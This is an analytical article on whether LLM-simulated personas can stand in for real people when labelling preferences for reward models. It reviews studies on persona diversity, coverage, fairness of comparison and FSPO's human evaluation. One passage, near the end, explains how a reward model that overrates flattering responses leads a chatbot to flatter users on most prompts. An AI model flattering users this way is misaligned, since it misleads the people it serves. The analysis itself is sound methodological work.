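The researchers then made "grounded" personas, each based on a real user's history, and free-form personas without one. To place both kinds in the same space, they collected the personas' reactions to a varied set of products and converted the reactions with Semantic Similarity Rating. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) introduced this technique, in which a model writes a free-text reaction and a text-embedding model measures how close it is in meaning to a reference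 statement for each point on a rating scale.

Finally, they compared both kinds of persona with real users and with three conventional ways of generating synthetic users. They used five measures of how well the distributions match and combined them into a Fidelity Gap Index. The main results held for two open models and four groups of products:

- Grounding reduced a distance called FPD, presumably a version of the Fréchet distance, about thirtyfold compared with free-form personas.
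- Grounded personas covered only 4.6–9.4% of real users.
- The average cosine similarity between personas in a group was 0.94–0.99, compared with 0.56–0.68 for matched real users. A value of 1 means that two users' tastes point in the same direction. These figures correspond to angles of roughly 8–20° between personas and 47–56° between people.
- Rank accuracy, which measures how well personas order individual products, was 0.72–0.85.

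A thirtyfold improvement in Fréchet distance can come from correcting the average alone. In the table of answer lengths, replacing personas that all want 1,050 words with personas that all want 275 also cuts the distance thirtyfold. The second set has the right average, but its personas are still identical. Grounding may have had a similar effect, bringing the personas closer to real shoppers on average without making them more varied.

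Personas can also achieve good rank accuracy without differing from one another. A thousand personas that always side with the majority would all have the same preferences, but they could still rank products well, as predictions of the average person can.

The low coverage figures are harder to interpret, because 200 perfect personas would also score 9.4% against 10,000 users. The cosine similarities are better evidence of a collapse because they can be compared with a human benchmark. In PRISM-X, simulated users' messages were far more alike than people's, which also suggests a collapse.

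### Can we trust the map?

All of these results depend on where the points are in the embedding space. A space trained on preferences is a sensible choice. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested how well distances in different spaces track people's ratings of political statements. In all three surveys, an ordinary text encoder did worse than versions adapted to preferences. But *The Persona Fidelity Gap* still relies on similarity of meaning to turn the personas' reactions into ratings. If two personas dislike a product for different reasons and to different degrees, but express this in similarly polite prose, this step may give them nearly the same rating.

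Part of the difference in variety could also come from how the positions were estimated. The real users' positions come from products they chose to buy and review, while the personas' come from simulated reactions to products the researchers picked. Noise could add to the difference too, since a position based on a handful of reviews is uncertain, and random errors make people look more different from each other than they are. To separate these effects, researchers could ask real shoppers to react to the same products in their own words, and estimate their positions with the same technique.

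Even complete knowledge of shopping tastes wouldn't show whether personas cover the range of preferences for chatbot responses. To measure that coverage, a developer could have people and personas judge the same pairs of responses, estimate both groups' weights on a shared set of features with the same method, and calculate coverage from the weights.

The combined index mixes realism and variety in one number, which is also Naeem and colleagues' criticism of the Fréchet distance. It may count the same fault several times, since FPD and cosine similarity can both change when personas are too alike. Its value also depends on how the measures are scaled, because a Fréchet distance has no upper limit but coverage can't exceed 1. Developers should look at the separate measures first.

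### More personas don't fill the gaps

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, give a reason to keep the measures separate. They combined 26 attributes at random to make 1,144 personas and had eight language models answer a 44-question personality questionnaire as each persona. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 Americans who had answered the same questions.

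Coverage ranged from 6% to 80% across models. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest coverage, even though its answers were the most varied and were spread evenly, so it would have ranked first on variety alone. Its personas mostly gave combinations of answers unlike those of any real participant.

Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, but the researchers estimated that its personas' answers vary locally in only 7.3 independent directions, compared with 14.4 for people's answers. A high coverage score doesn't rule out this lack of variety. In an illustration from the paper, a single line winding through a cloud of people passes through enough circles to score 89%, even though everyone on the line differs in only one way.

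To see whether larger sets would help, Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurements with 50 to 1,100 personas and with human samples of the same sizes. Human coverage rose quickly and leveled off, while the models' coverage grew slowly and stayed far lower. Because the sample sizes matched, this is good evidence that the gaps come from the models. Further training on role-play reduced coverage from 47% to 16% for a Llama model and from 64% to 56% for a Qwen model.

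Making personas follow their descriptions more closely may also make them more extreme. In every model whose personas closely followed their assigned traits, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those assigned a low level. Differences between real groups are usually below half a standard deviation. The models tested were mostly small open models answering personality questions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models or for choices between responses.

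If the personas cover every taste but in the wrong proportions, a developer with some human data can correct the proportions by weighting. In the example with shares of 80/15/5, labels from personas that want short answers would count 0.625 times each, labels from those that want medium answers twice, and labels from those that want long answers four times. This restores the real shares of 50/30/20, although 100 weighted personas provide only about as much information as 58 from a correctly balanced set. But if none of the personas want long answers, the developer has no such labels to weight and has to get them from people who do.

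## How can personas from different sources be compared fairly?

A developer who wants the best persona source could start with published scores. In Dong and colleagues' tests, for example, users disagreed on more pairs in P-SOUPS than in PersonalLLM. But this doesn't show that writing tastes into personas gives more varied users than mixing reward models, because the datasets differ in nearly everything else too:

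| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Who or what chooses | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 10,000 | Written to follow opposite instructions | GPT-4 and a fixed rule | 8 |
| PERSONA | 3,868 divisive ones from PRISM | A draft and a rewrite for one persona | GPT-4, by rewriting | 1,586 |
| PersonalLLM | 10,402 open-ended ones | Answers from eight language models | Mixtures of ten reward models | Any number |
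| *SynthesizeMe!* | Real users' own | Answers those users received | Llama models | 854 |

Any of these columns could explain a difference in scores. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that features of 68 survey questions explain 61% of the variation in how badly language models reproduced people's answers, so a source can look better just because it was tested on easier questions. The number of users matters because a small set has low coverage even if its personas are perfect.

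Small changes in settings also affect the results. In the dataset where Ahn and colleagues had retest answers, changing only the prompt, output format, temperature or model made de-meaned R² vary from 3.87% to 6.21%. That difference is about as large as the gain from replacing demographics with a full survey record in another of their datasets.

### The same pairs, format and budget

The developer should choose the prompts and response pairs first, without using any of the persona sources. If a language model rewrote one response for each persona, as in PERSONA, each source would be tested on different pairs. Community Alignment is a convenient place to get the prompts and pairs, because part of it records many people's choices among the same responses. Every persona should judge the same pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The set should include some pairs that people mostly agree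 on, since these are common in ordinary use.

The personas also need to be in the same format. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gave language models personas of 522 real people, either as survey answers or as a story. The survey format predicted decisions more accurately for most models and prompting methods, so a source that provides survey answers could outperform one that provides stories because of the format alone.

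One solution is to convert every source to a shared list of attributes. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the same 1,290 attributes for biographies, shopping reviews, PRISM profiles and synthetic people. They left an attribute blank when a real person's record had no information about it. Filling these gaps with a language model is risky because, as *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found, adding more model-written content can make simulated opinions more biased. It would also make the sources more alike, which would hide differences the comparison is meant to find.

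A shared format discards whatever doesn't fit, such as the worked examples in *SynthesizeMe!*. The developer can therefore test each source twice, once in the shared format to compare the information it contains, and once in its own format to see how well it works in practice. PersonalLLM's users have no descriptions, so the developer can compare their labels with those from other sources but can't run the users through a labeling model.

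With 200 personas per source, 200 pairs, both orders and three labeling models, each source needs 200 × 200 × 2 × 3 = 240,000 queries, plus some repeats. Using the same number of queries for 2,000 personas with 20 pairs each would improve coverage but make each persona's tastes harder to estimate. The sources should therefore have equal numbers of personas and equal numbers of labels per persona. They should also have access to the same amount of human data. If one source builds personas from 5,000 real choices, a census-based source should be allowed to use 5,000 too, perhaps to reweight its personas.

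The developer should write all this down before seeing any results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* points out that even choosing whether to ask questions together or one at a time may change the output. Someone who tries ten setups with a favorite source and one with its rivals will probably find that the favorite wins. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) reports that its own personas beat widely used sets on seven tasks. Every set was tested on the same tasks, but the result calls for some caution because the people who made the winning set also ran the comparison.

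### Several labeling models

Each source should go through at least two or three labeling models, because the best source for one may not be the best for another. Bang and colleagues wrote lasting quirks into their personas to make the correlations between simulated opinions more realistic. They also tried a shortcut, in which the language model never saw the quirks and arithmetic shifted its answer probabilities instead. The errors in the correlations were:

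| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Quirks added by arithmetic | 1.74 | 2.46 |
| Quirks written into the persona | 1.65 | 1.70 |

The shortcut works nearly as well as the full method on Qwen but barely works on Gemma, so a developer who tested only Qwen would be misled. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, found something similar when they tested four ways of building personas on twelve models. Personas primed for the scenario reproduced people's behavior much better, but whether they helped with people's attitudes depended on the model.

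If the developer runs personas from every source on every model, they can measure how much of the result comes from the source and how much from the model. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did this for a simulated social network by rotating which of five open models played which persona. They then trained classifiers to identify the persona or the model behind each of 145,090 posts and comments from the words alone. The classifiers identified the right persona 32.6% of the time (2.3% by chance) and the right model 92% of the time (20% by chance).

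So the personas did affect what the models wrote. We can't tell from these two rates whether personas or models mattered more, because picking one of 43 personas is much harder than picking one of five models. The number of comments each post received gives a more direct comparison. In networks with two models, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variance in that number and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the choice of model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%.

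These were social media posts rather than preference labels, and two personas could share all of a model's favorite phrases and still choose different responses. How much the model matters relative to the persona also depends on how different the personas are. For example, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' ADHD personas differed so much that the choice of model hardly mattered. A developer therefore has to measure the relative influence of model and persona on the choices that will train the reward model.

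A difference is more likely to come from the personas if it appears with every labeling model. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) simulated users of a home assistant with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With all three, the assistant more often satisfied personas that put comfort first than personas that wanted devices to run for less time. When the models agree on the direction of a difference but not its size, the developer can report the direction with some confidence and give the size separately for each model.

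### Groups without personas, and a group of people

The comparison also needs labels from the same models without any persona. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) applies this idea to reward models by training *SynthesizeMe!* with and without the persona under the same settings. A second control is a persona with irrelevant details. When Bang and colleagues replaced the personas' quirks with hobbies and routines, the error in the correlations was 2.10, higher than with the real quirks but lower than the 2.51 for demographics alone. Some of the gain therefore probably came from giving each persona its own details, even irrelevant ones.

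Finally, some real people should judge the same pairs, and some of them should judge a few pairs twice. Without their answers, a developer who sees that personas strongly affect a model's answers can't tell whether the effect is realistic or exaggerated. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), respondents' attributes accounted for 0.192 of the variance in real people's answers, while the persona accounted for 0.617 of the variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 with GPT-5-mini. The simulated shares were about 3.2 and 2.4 times the human one.

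Personas should be close to people in repeatability, disagreement with one another and the share of cyclic preferences, so the scorecard should show the human figure next to each of these scores. Coverage should be compared with that of an equally large sample of people. For agreement with individuals, the ceiling is how consistently people repeat their own answers, and the baseline personas should exceed is how accurately the average person's answer predicts each individual's.

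### How much could be luck?

Suppose two sources each have 100 personas, and every persona judges four pairs for each of 50 prompts, so each source produces 20,000 labels. Source A's labels match the human majority 4 percentage points more often than Source B's. If the labels were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be about 3 to 5 points.

The labels aren't independent, because many personas answer the same prompts. If A's advantage varies between the 50 prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error is 20/√50 ≈ 2.8 points. The interval then runs from about −1.5 to 9.5, so A might not be better. Narrowing the interval would take more prompts, since more personas would barely help.

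The developer can account for both kinds of variation by resampling personas and prompts together:

1. Draw 100 personas from each source at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 50 prompts in the same way, and use the same draw for both sources. Keep all the pairs that belong to each prompt.
3. Calculate the difference between the sources.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

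The developer should draw the same prompts for both sources, because a hard prompt lowers both scores and its effect should mostly cancel out in the comparison. Results also vary with the wording of the template. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated people's answers vary systematically between prompts that mean the same thing, so the developer should write several versions of the template and draw from those as well. Three labeling models are too few to resample, so it's better to show each model's results separately.

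### One labeling model, three persona sources

The existing studies closest to this design all use survey questions. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) kept the labeling model fixed (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and made 1,000 personas each from social survey answers, film critics' reviews, and Amazon purchase histories. They then compared the personas' answers with real people's answers on more than 300 questions.

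They use four measures:

- Top-rank match is 1 if the personas' most popular answer is also people's favorite. If people's top answers are statistically tied, any of them counts.
- Rank correlation compares the full order of the answers. It's rescaled so that 1 means the same order and 0 the reverse.
- Total variation distance is the same measure as before.
- Distribution homogeneity is a significance test. It gives 1 if a chi-squared test can't tell the personas' answers from people's, and 0 if it can.

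The ranking measures ignore how large a majority is, so a 51/49 split matches a 99/1 split perfectly. Total variation measures the size of the difference but not whether the majority changed. For example, 57% of people said they limit sugar, but only 34% of personas did. The distance is a moderate 0.23, even though the personas got the majority wrong.

The table gives the average top-rank match (higher is better) and total variation (lower is better). The last column shows a baseline that spreads answers over the options in a bell curve without using the question's text.

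| Survey and measure | Social surveys | Film reviews | Purchases | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, top match | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| General Social Survey, distance | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Family and relationships, top match | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Family and relationships, distance | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Politics, top match | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
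| Politics, distance | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Personas built from social surveys did best on politics, but those built from purchases beat them on family and relationships. On the General Social Survey, the three sources did not differ significantly in how often they matched the most common human answer. The bell curve had the lowest distance from the human answers in two of the three surveys because the personas' answers clustered on one or two options. A developer who looked only at distance would conclude that no source was worth using for those two surveys, even though personas matched the most common answers on the General Social Survey far more often than the bell curve did.

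Almost no question passed the significance test, partly because the samples were large. With 1,000 personas and 2,500 people, a gap of about 4 percentage points is enough to fail an evenly split yes/no question, compared with about 14 points with 50 personas. A source could pass more often just by having fewer personas, which is another reason to use the same number from each source.

A preference pair has only two possible orders, so apart from ties, rank correlation and top-rank match both show whether the personas picked the majority's choice. The four measures are fully distinct only when personas rank several responses to the same prompt. Łajewska and colleagues used one prompt and didn't repeat their runs, so the smaller gaps between sources may not replicate.

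### Invented people, shoppers and survey respondents

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) compared more sources and included better controls. The researchers tried to reproduce the answers of demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49, in five sets of US survey questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 30 personas for each group. Each persona gave a percentage for every answer, and the researchers averaged the percentages. They gave the model no information about the group in one baseline and only the group's defining attribute in another, as in "You are male."

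The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers:

| What the model saw | General survey | Guns | Gender | Gender experiments | Inequality experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.311 | 0.241 |
| One attribute | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.130 | 0.323 | 0.204 |
| Personas a language model invented | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.157 | 0.330 | 0.191 |
| Personas from film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.315 | 0.203 |
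| Personas from shopping histories | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.309 | 0.208 |
| Personas from other surveys | 0.167–0.192 | 0.195–0.204 | 0.149–0.172 | 0.320–0.364 | 0.205–0.251 |

One attribute usually did better than a whole persona. Surprisingly, answers to other surveys were no better a source than shopping histories. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with two open models and say the conclusions hold for them too. But counting how often each source beat the one-attribute baseline gives a less uniform picture:

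| Persona source | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's invention | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Film reviews | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Shopping histories | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Other surveys | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

With Qwen, shopping histories came out ahead in every comparison. Many of the margins are tiny, and the researchers ran most conditions only once, so any single result is weak evidence. Still, testing only Qwen would have made personas look much better. This is partly because Qwen's one-attribute baseline was less accurate than Claude's on all five surveys, and so easier to beat.

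Sorting errors also contributed to the poor results. A language model inferred each person's sex, party and other attributes from their record, and wrong guesses put personas in the wrong groups. Sorting the same personas by survey respondents' true demographics reduced the distance in all 12 comparisons, and the personas beat the one-attribute baseline in six of them, up from one. A developer who didn't check the sorting would have wrongly blamed the survey answers for the extra distance.

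The most relevant source was a person's answers to other questions in the same survey. Personas built from answers to 80% of the General Social Survey's questions, plus true demographics, had an average distance of 0.134 on the remaining questions, compared with 0.149 for the one-attribute baseline. They did better than the baseline in all three random splits. Without the demographics, the average distance was 0.163, and the personas did worse than the baseline in all three splits.

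The main limitation for reward learning is that each persona gave percentages, which describe a spread of opinion, whereas a preference label requires a single answer. In a pilot study, the totals were less accurate when personas had to choose one answer, because they tended to choose the same one.

### Which details help, and when

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) studied which attributes to include in a persona when a full survey record is available. They had six open models predict answers to 20 questions from each of four surveys in the US and Germany. Half of the questions were those with the most varied answers, and half were those with the least. Each persona had five attributes, and the researchers compared six ways of choosing them.

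Models with personas matched people's answers better than models without them on questions where answers varied a lot, but worse on questions where people mostly agreed. This makes sense if a model's default answer is usually the majority's, since a persona can then only pull the model away from an answer that was already right for most people. The ranking of two persona sources could therefore reverse if one study used mostly divisive pairs and the other used mostly pairs that people agree on. Developers should report results for the two kinds of pair separately.

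Statistical methods chose better attributes than the language models did. The best methods picked the attributes most strongly correlated with the answer, or most useful to a standard prediction algorithm. But the statistical methods used people's real answers to the target question, while the language models were given only the wording of the questions. The result is good evidence that a little human data helps in choosing attributes, but weaker evidence that language models would choose badly given the same information.

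One method built personas from the same five attributes for every question in a survey, without considering whether they were relevant. Even these personas did better than none. Any variety in the prompt probably helps when the alternative is to ask a model the same thing thousands of times, so a control with irrelevant details is useful.

### An invented scorecard

A source can improve on one measure and still be poor on another. In *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, grounded personas had a much lower Fréchet distance than free-form ones but were still too alike. The following scorecard, with invented sources and numbers, shows how a developer might deal with this. Source A consists of 200 census profiles, and Source B of 200 personas written from anonymous forum histories. The same labeling model judged the same pairs for both sources, and 200 people provide the reference.

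| Measure | People | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when asked again in the other order | 82% | 84% | 72% |
| Disagreement between two personas | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| The same, minus disagreement with oneself | 18 points | 6 points | 14 points |
| Majority choice matches people's | 93% | 88% | 80% |
| Coverage (k = 5) | 97% | 31% | 74% |

Source A is about as consistent as people, and Source B has much better coverage. The lasting differences between B's personas are smaller than those between people. B's personas appear to disagree more than people do because 28 of the 42 points of disagreement come from personas contradicting themselves.

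If the developer wants a pooled reward model that ranks responses, A is the better choice, because its majority agrees with the human majority more often. Noise in individual answers can't explain B's lower score, since 200 personas vote on every pair and most of that noise averages out.

A developer who wants to learn shared features and then fit them to new users should probably choose B, because extra labels can make up for B's inconsistency but can't add the tastes that A's personas lack. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, B needs about 2.3 times as many labels as a perfectly consistent source and A about 1.5 times, so B needs roughly 50% more labels than A. A developer who wants to predict what a particular person would choose can't use this scorecard to pick a source, because neither source has personas matched to people who judged the pairs.

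A total score would hide all of this, and it could favor either source depending on how the developer scales the measures. Suppose the developer averages consistency, majority choice and coverage after rescaling each so that chance is 0 and the human level or above is 100. Chance is 50% for consistency and majority choice, and 0% for coverage. A gets 73 and B gets 72. If the developer instead divides each score by the human figure before averaging, which sounds just as reasonable, A gets 76 and B gets 83.

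## Do good scores predict a reward model that works for real people?

The advice about the invented scorecard relied on reasoning alone. Better coverage should help a developer who wants to learn shared features, but confirming this would require training a reward model on each source and testing each model on people. Most of the studies described so far only score the labels or test on more personas.

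In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated over a million synthetic preferences, checked the data, trained a model on it and asked real people whether they liked the results. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the work in 2026.

### A million labels and three data checks

FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) trains a language model to personalize its answers from a few of a user's choices. In each training step, the model reads several pairs of answers that one persona has judged and learns from that persona's label on another pair. After training on many personas, it should be able to learn a new person's preferences from a few examples.

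The method has no separate reward model. The reward of response y to prompt x depends on how much likelier the trained model makes it than the original model did:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the original, β is a constant, and x includes the user's past choices. The main version of FSPO trains toward a fixed gap of ½ between the two rewards, so the gap doesn't keep growing when labels never vary, as it does in Bradley–Terry training.

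The 1.378 million examples cover three tasks: reviews of films and books, explanations for readers with different levels of education, and general questions. Only the last task, called Roleplay, led to a human test. It has about 420,000 examples and 1,500 personas, which started as combinations of age, gender and region. The researchers shaped this data in three ways:

- They made the responses more varied. A language model first listed different viewpoints on a question, such as learning to cook from videos or from a class, and then wrote a response for each. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between responses to a question fell from 0.94 to 0.78. Using several models lowered it to 0.71.
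- They refined vague personas. If a description didn't settle which response the persona would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description that would justify the choice in future.
- They measured how often personas disagreed, and regenerated the data if they disagreed too much. Some overlap in tastes helps a model apply what it has learned about one user to another.

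To check the second step, the researchers measured the entropy of GPT-4o's labels. Entropy is 0.69 nats for a coin flip and 0 for a label that never changes. Refinement lowered the labels' entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If all pairs were equally uncertain, that would be a change from a 66/34 split to about 97/3.

This makes the personas much more repeatable but not more realistic. If a coin flip decides that the bus driver's persona likes vegan recipes, the persona will like them consistently, regardless of what real bus drivers like. Singh and colleagues borrowed an idea from robotics called domain randomization rather than trying to reproduce particular people. In domain randomization, a robot trains in many randomized simulations so that the real world falls within their range. They also argue that random choices counteract stereotypes, because a persona can end up with any combination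 of tastes.

If that is right, coverage matters more than whether any one persona resembles a real person. But the third step could reduce coverage, because personas with rare tastes are likely to disagree most with the others.

### From 83% with personas to 68% with people

Singh and colleagues first had GPT-4o compare responses on behalf of personas that the model hadn't trained on. The table shows how often each method beat the original model, Llama 3.2 3B, on Roleplay:

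| Method | Win rate with simulated users |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's past choices in its prompt | 63.2% |
| Pooled training on everyone's preferences | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO that first writes a description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona in its prompt | 90.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 87% is an average over several tasks. The human study used the model trained on Roleplay, so 82.6% is the right figure to compare with the study's results.

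For that study, the researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific, evenly split across genders and continents. Each participant chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and the model used these choices as its examples. Participants then chose between an FSPO response and a baseline response to each of 11 more questions. The researchers kept the two responses similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints.

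People preferred FSPO to the original model 68.2% of the time. They preferred it 72.3% of the time to a model fine-tuned to imitate the varied responses in the dataset. The 70% in the paper's abstract is roughly the average of these results.

Fifty people answering 11 questions would make 550 choices, but the reported p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ is consistent with about 250. Only about half of the participants may therefore have seen each baseline. In that case, the 95% interval for the 68.2% win rate would be roughly 62–74%, or somewhat wider after accounting for each person giving several answers. Either way, people clearly preferred FSPO's responses.

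The simulated test was easier in two ways, so the drop from 82.6% to 68.2% doesn't directly measure how much the personas got wrong. GPT-4o had also helped make the training labels, so a model could win partly by learning GPT-4o's preferences. The researchers also discarded simulated verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, which tend to be close calls. If a quarter of the verdicts had changed this way, counting each as half a win would lower 82.6% to 74.5%.

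### How much of the 68% is personalization?

Some of FSPO's advantage has nothing to do with the individual user. In the simulated test, the pooled model won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model while knowing nothing about the user. Under the Bradley–Terry model, FSPO's 82.6% then implies that it would beat the pooled model only about 64% of the time:

(0.826 / 0.174) / (0.724 / 0.276) ≈ 1.81, and 1.81 / 2.81 ≈ 0.64

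The human study did not compare FSPO with a model trained on pooled preferences. It also did not show participants responses personalized for someone else as a control, and neither did PReF's volunteer test. If pooled training accounted for the same share of the gain among people as among personas, people would prefer FSPO to a pooled model about 57% of the time. This estimate is rough, but it shows why the 68% is better evidence that training on persona labels improved the model than that it personalized the model.

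The human results are also slight evidence that personas and people might rank methods differently. People preferred FSPO over the fine-tuned model by a wider margin than over the original model, which suggests that fine-tuning hadn't helped. By contrast, simulated users preferred a fine-tuned model to the original 62.8% of the time. However, the two human results differ only slightly, and the two tests may not have used the same fine-tuned model.

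A further test used real people's labels from PRISM. FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. But it is unclear from the paper whether the model was trained on PRISM labels or only on synthetic ones. If it was trained on PRISM labels, the result shows that the method works on human data but provides no evidence about the personas.

### Ablations with no people in them

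To learn which properties of the data matter, researchers remove or reduce one ingredient at a time, a procedure called ablation. Singh and colleagues varied the amount of preference data per user and the number of example choices the model sees. The table gives the win rate at four settings of each:

| What they varied | Lowest setting | Second | Third | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each user's data (10%, 25%, 50%, 100%) | 70.1% | 69.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
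| Number of example choices (1, 2, 4, 8) | 65.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 82.6% |

The paper describes both increases as monotonic, although the win rate dips slightly between 10% and 25% of the data. More importantly, all the results come from simulated users, so the ablations don't test whether they transfer to real people.

They also leave out the properties that the data checks measured. Singh and colleagues report that diversity and consistent structure were "crucial" for transfer to real users. Showing this would have required training one model on unrefined personas and another on less varied responses, then testing both on people. Their evidence is that refinement lowered entropy, that viewpoints lowered similarity, and that people liked the finished model. Diversity and structure may well have helped, but the model might have done just as well with people if the entropy had stayed at 0.64.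 The researchers call the human study preliminary and recommend further ablations with human evaluation.

The version of FSPO that writes a description of the user raised the simulated win rate from 82.6% to 90.3%, but the human study doesn't report a result for it.

### Poor agreement, similar results

An older experiment compared the finished systems trained with human and synthetic labels, though in a much simpler setting. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. The labeler compared two clips of the figure and picked the better attempt. A reward model learned from these choices, and a control program, or policy, learned to move the figure in ways that earned a high reward.

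The human label for each pair was the majority choice of 50 people. The synthetic labeler was a formula, not a persona. It always picked the clip that scored higher under a reward function experts had written for the task.

In the first round, both kinds of labeler judged the same clips, so differences in the results came from the labels. The researchers scored each policy by the expert-written reward, with 1 meaning that it did as well as a policy trained directly on that reward:

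| First round | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and synthetic labels match | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score with human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score with synthetic labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Running had the lowest agreement but the smallest difference in performance, so close agreement wasn't necessary for similar results. The human labels produced better policies in all three tasks, even though the scores came from the synthetic labeler's own formula. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this is because people could declare a tie. The synthetic labeler always chose a winner, even when both clips showed little more than random flailing.

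Ties may also explain part of the low agreement, because a human tie never matches a synthetic label. Running is the hardest task, so after one round even the policy trained on the expert-written reward had probably learned very little. Two other policies can then easily match it and each other. With only three tasks, the ordering is weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter.

The full training run, with ten rounds of labels, gives more reason for caution. Policies trained on synthetic labels and those trained on human labels performed almost equally until the last round. After that round, the synthetic-label policies scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for standing, walking and running, while the human-label policies scored 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53. A developer who stopped the comparison before the last round would have concluded that the two sources were interchangeable.

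These scores use the expert-written formula as the correct answer, so people's labels score lower when people want something else. When the figure was trained to "walk" from people's labels, it ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once. For a chatbot, people's preferences are the target, and no expert has a formula for them.

Metcalf and colleagues also found that training only on the pairs people agree about most did not improve the policy. The 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave a worse policy than 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 versus 0.66) and walking (0.56 versus 0.87), and about the same for running.

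### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Extra labels can make up for random mistakes because these mistakes don't change the order of the responses. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to B, and the labeling process flips 20% of labels at random. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which shrinks the Bradley–Terry gap from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. The order stays the same as long as the process flips fewer than half of the labels.

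Mistakes on near-ties are also mostly harmless, even if they are consistent. If the bus driver barely cares which of two recipes he gets, he is hardly worse off if a reward model ranks the wrong one first.

Systematic errors are worse, because a chatbot trained on the reward model will learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose one response in ten flatters the user, and personas always prefer flattering responses to non-flattering ones, while real users always prefer the opposite. The personas otherwise match people perfectly. Two random responses differ in flattery 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so the personas' labels are 82% correct, far better than anything in PRISM-X.

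Now suppose the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of eight responses. The probability that at least one of them flatters the user is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%, and whenever one does, the reward model will pick a flattering response. Errors in 18% of the labels therefore lead to bad answers on 57% of prompts, or 81% with sixteen responses. If 18% of the labels had instead been wrong at random, a reward model with enough data would have picked the right response nearly every time. Agreement with people is 82% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from that score alone which reward model is safe to use.

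Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, deliberately corrupted persona ratings to compare the effects of different kinds of error. Fourteen personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, rated answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings from the scores of ten specialized judges. With uncorrupted ratings, the model explained about 57% of the variation in ratings. It still explained more than 50% when up to 30% of the data came from personas with random noise added. The figure fell below 40% when half of the data came from personas that consistently rated too high or too low, or that avoided extreme ratings.

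That fits the general pattern, but these systematic errors would often disappear in preference pairs. A persona that adds two points to every rating, or squeezes its ratings into the range from 2 to 8, still puts the responses in the same order. Flattery, by contrast, changes the order. The experiment also tested everything against simulated ratings.

Sprejer and colleagues also trained the same kind of model to predict the average rating of all 14 personas instead of one persona's rating, and it explained 69.5% of the variation. The average ratings were easier to predict because averaging removed the disagreements between personas, but a personalized reward model needs to learn those disagreements.

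### New York, Jakarta and a panel of personas

A theoretical result might seem to make all this checking unnecessary. Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, asks when personas can replace the people in an A/B test, where a company shows different versions of something to different users and compares the results. He proves that the swap amounts to changing the population, like moving the test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold:

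- The method under test sees only an aggregate result, such as an average score, and no individual votes or identities.
- The result depends only on what the method submitted, and the evaluators don't know which method produced it.

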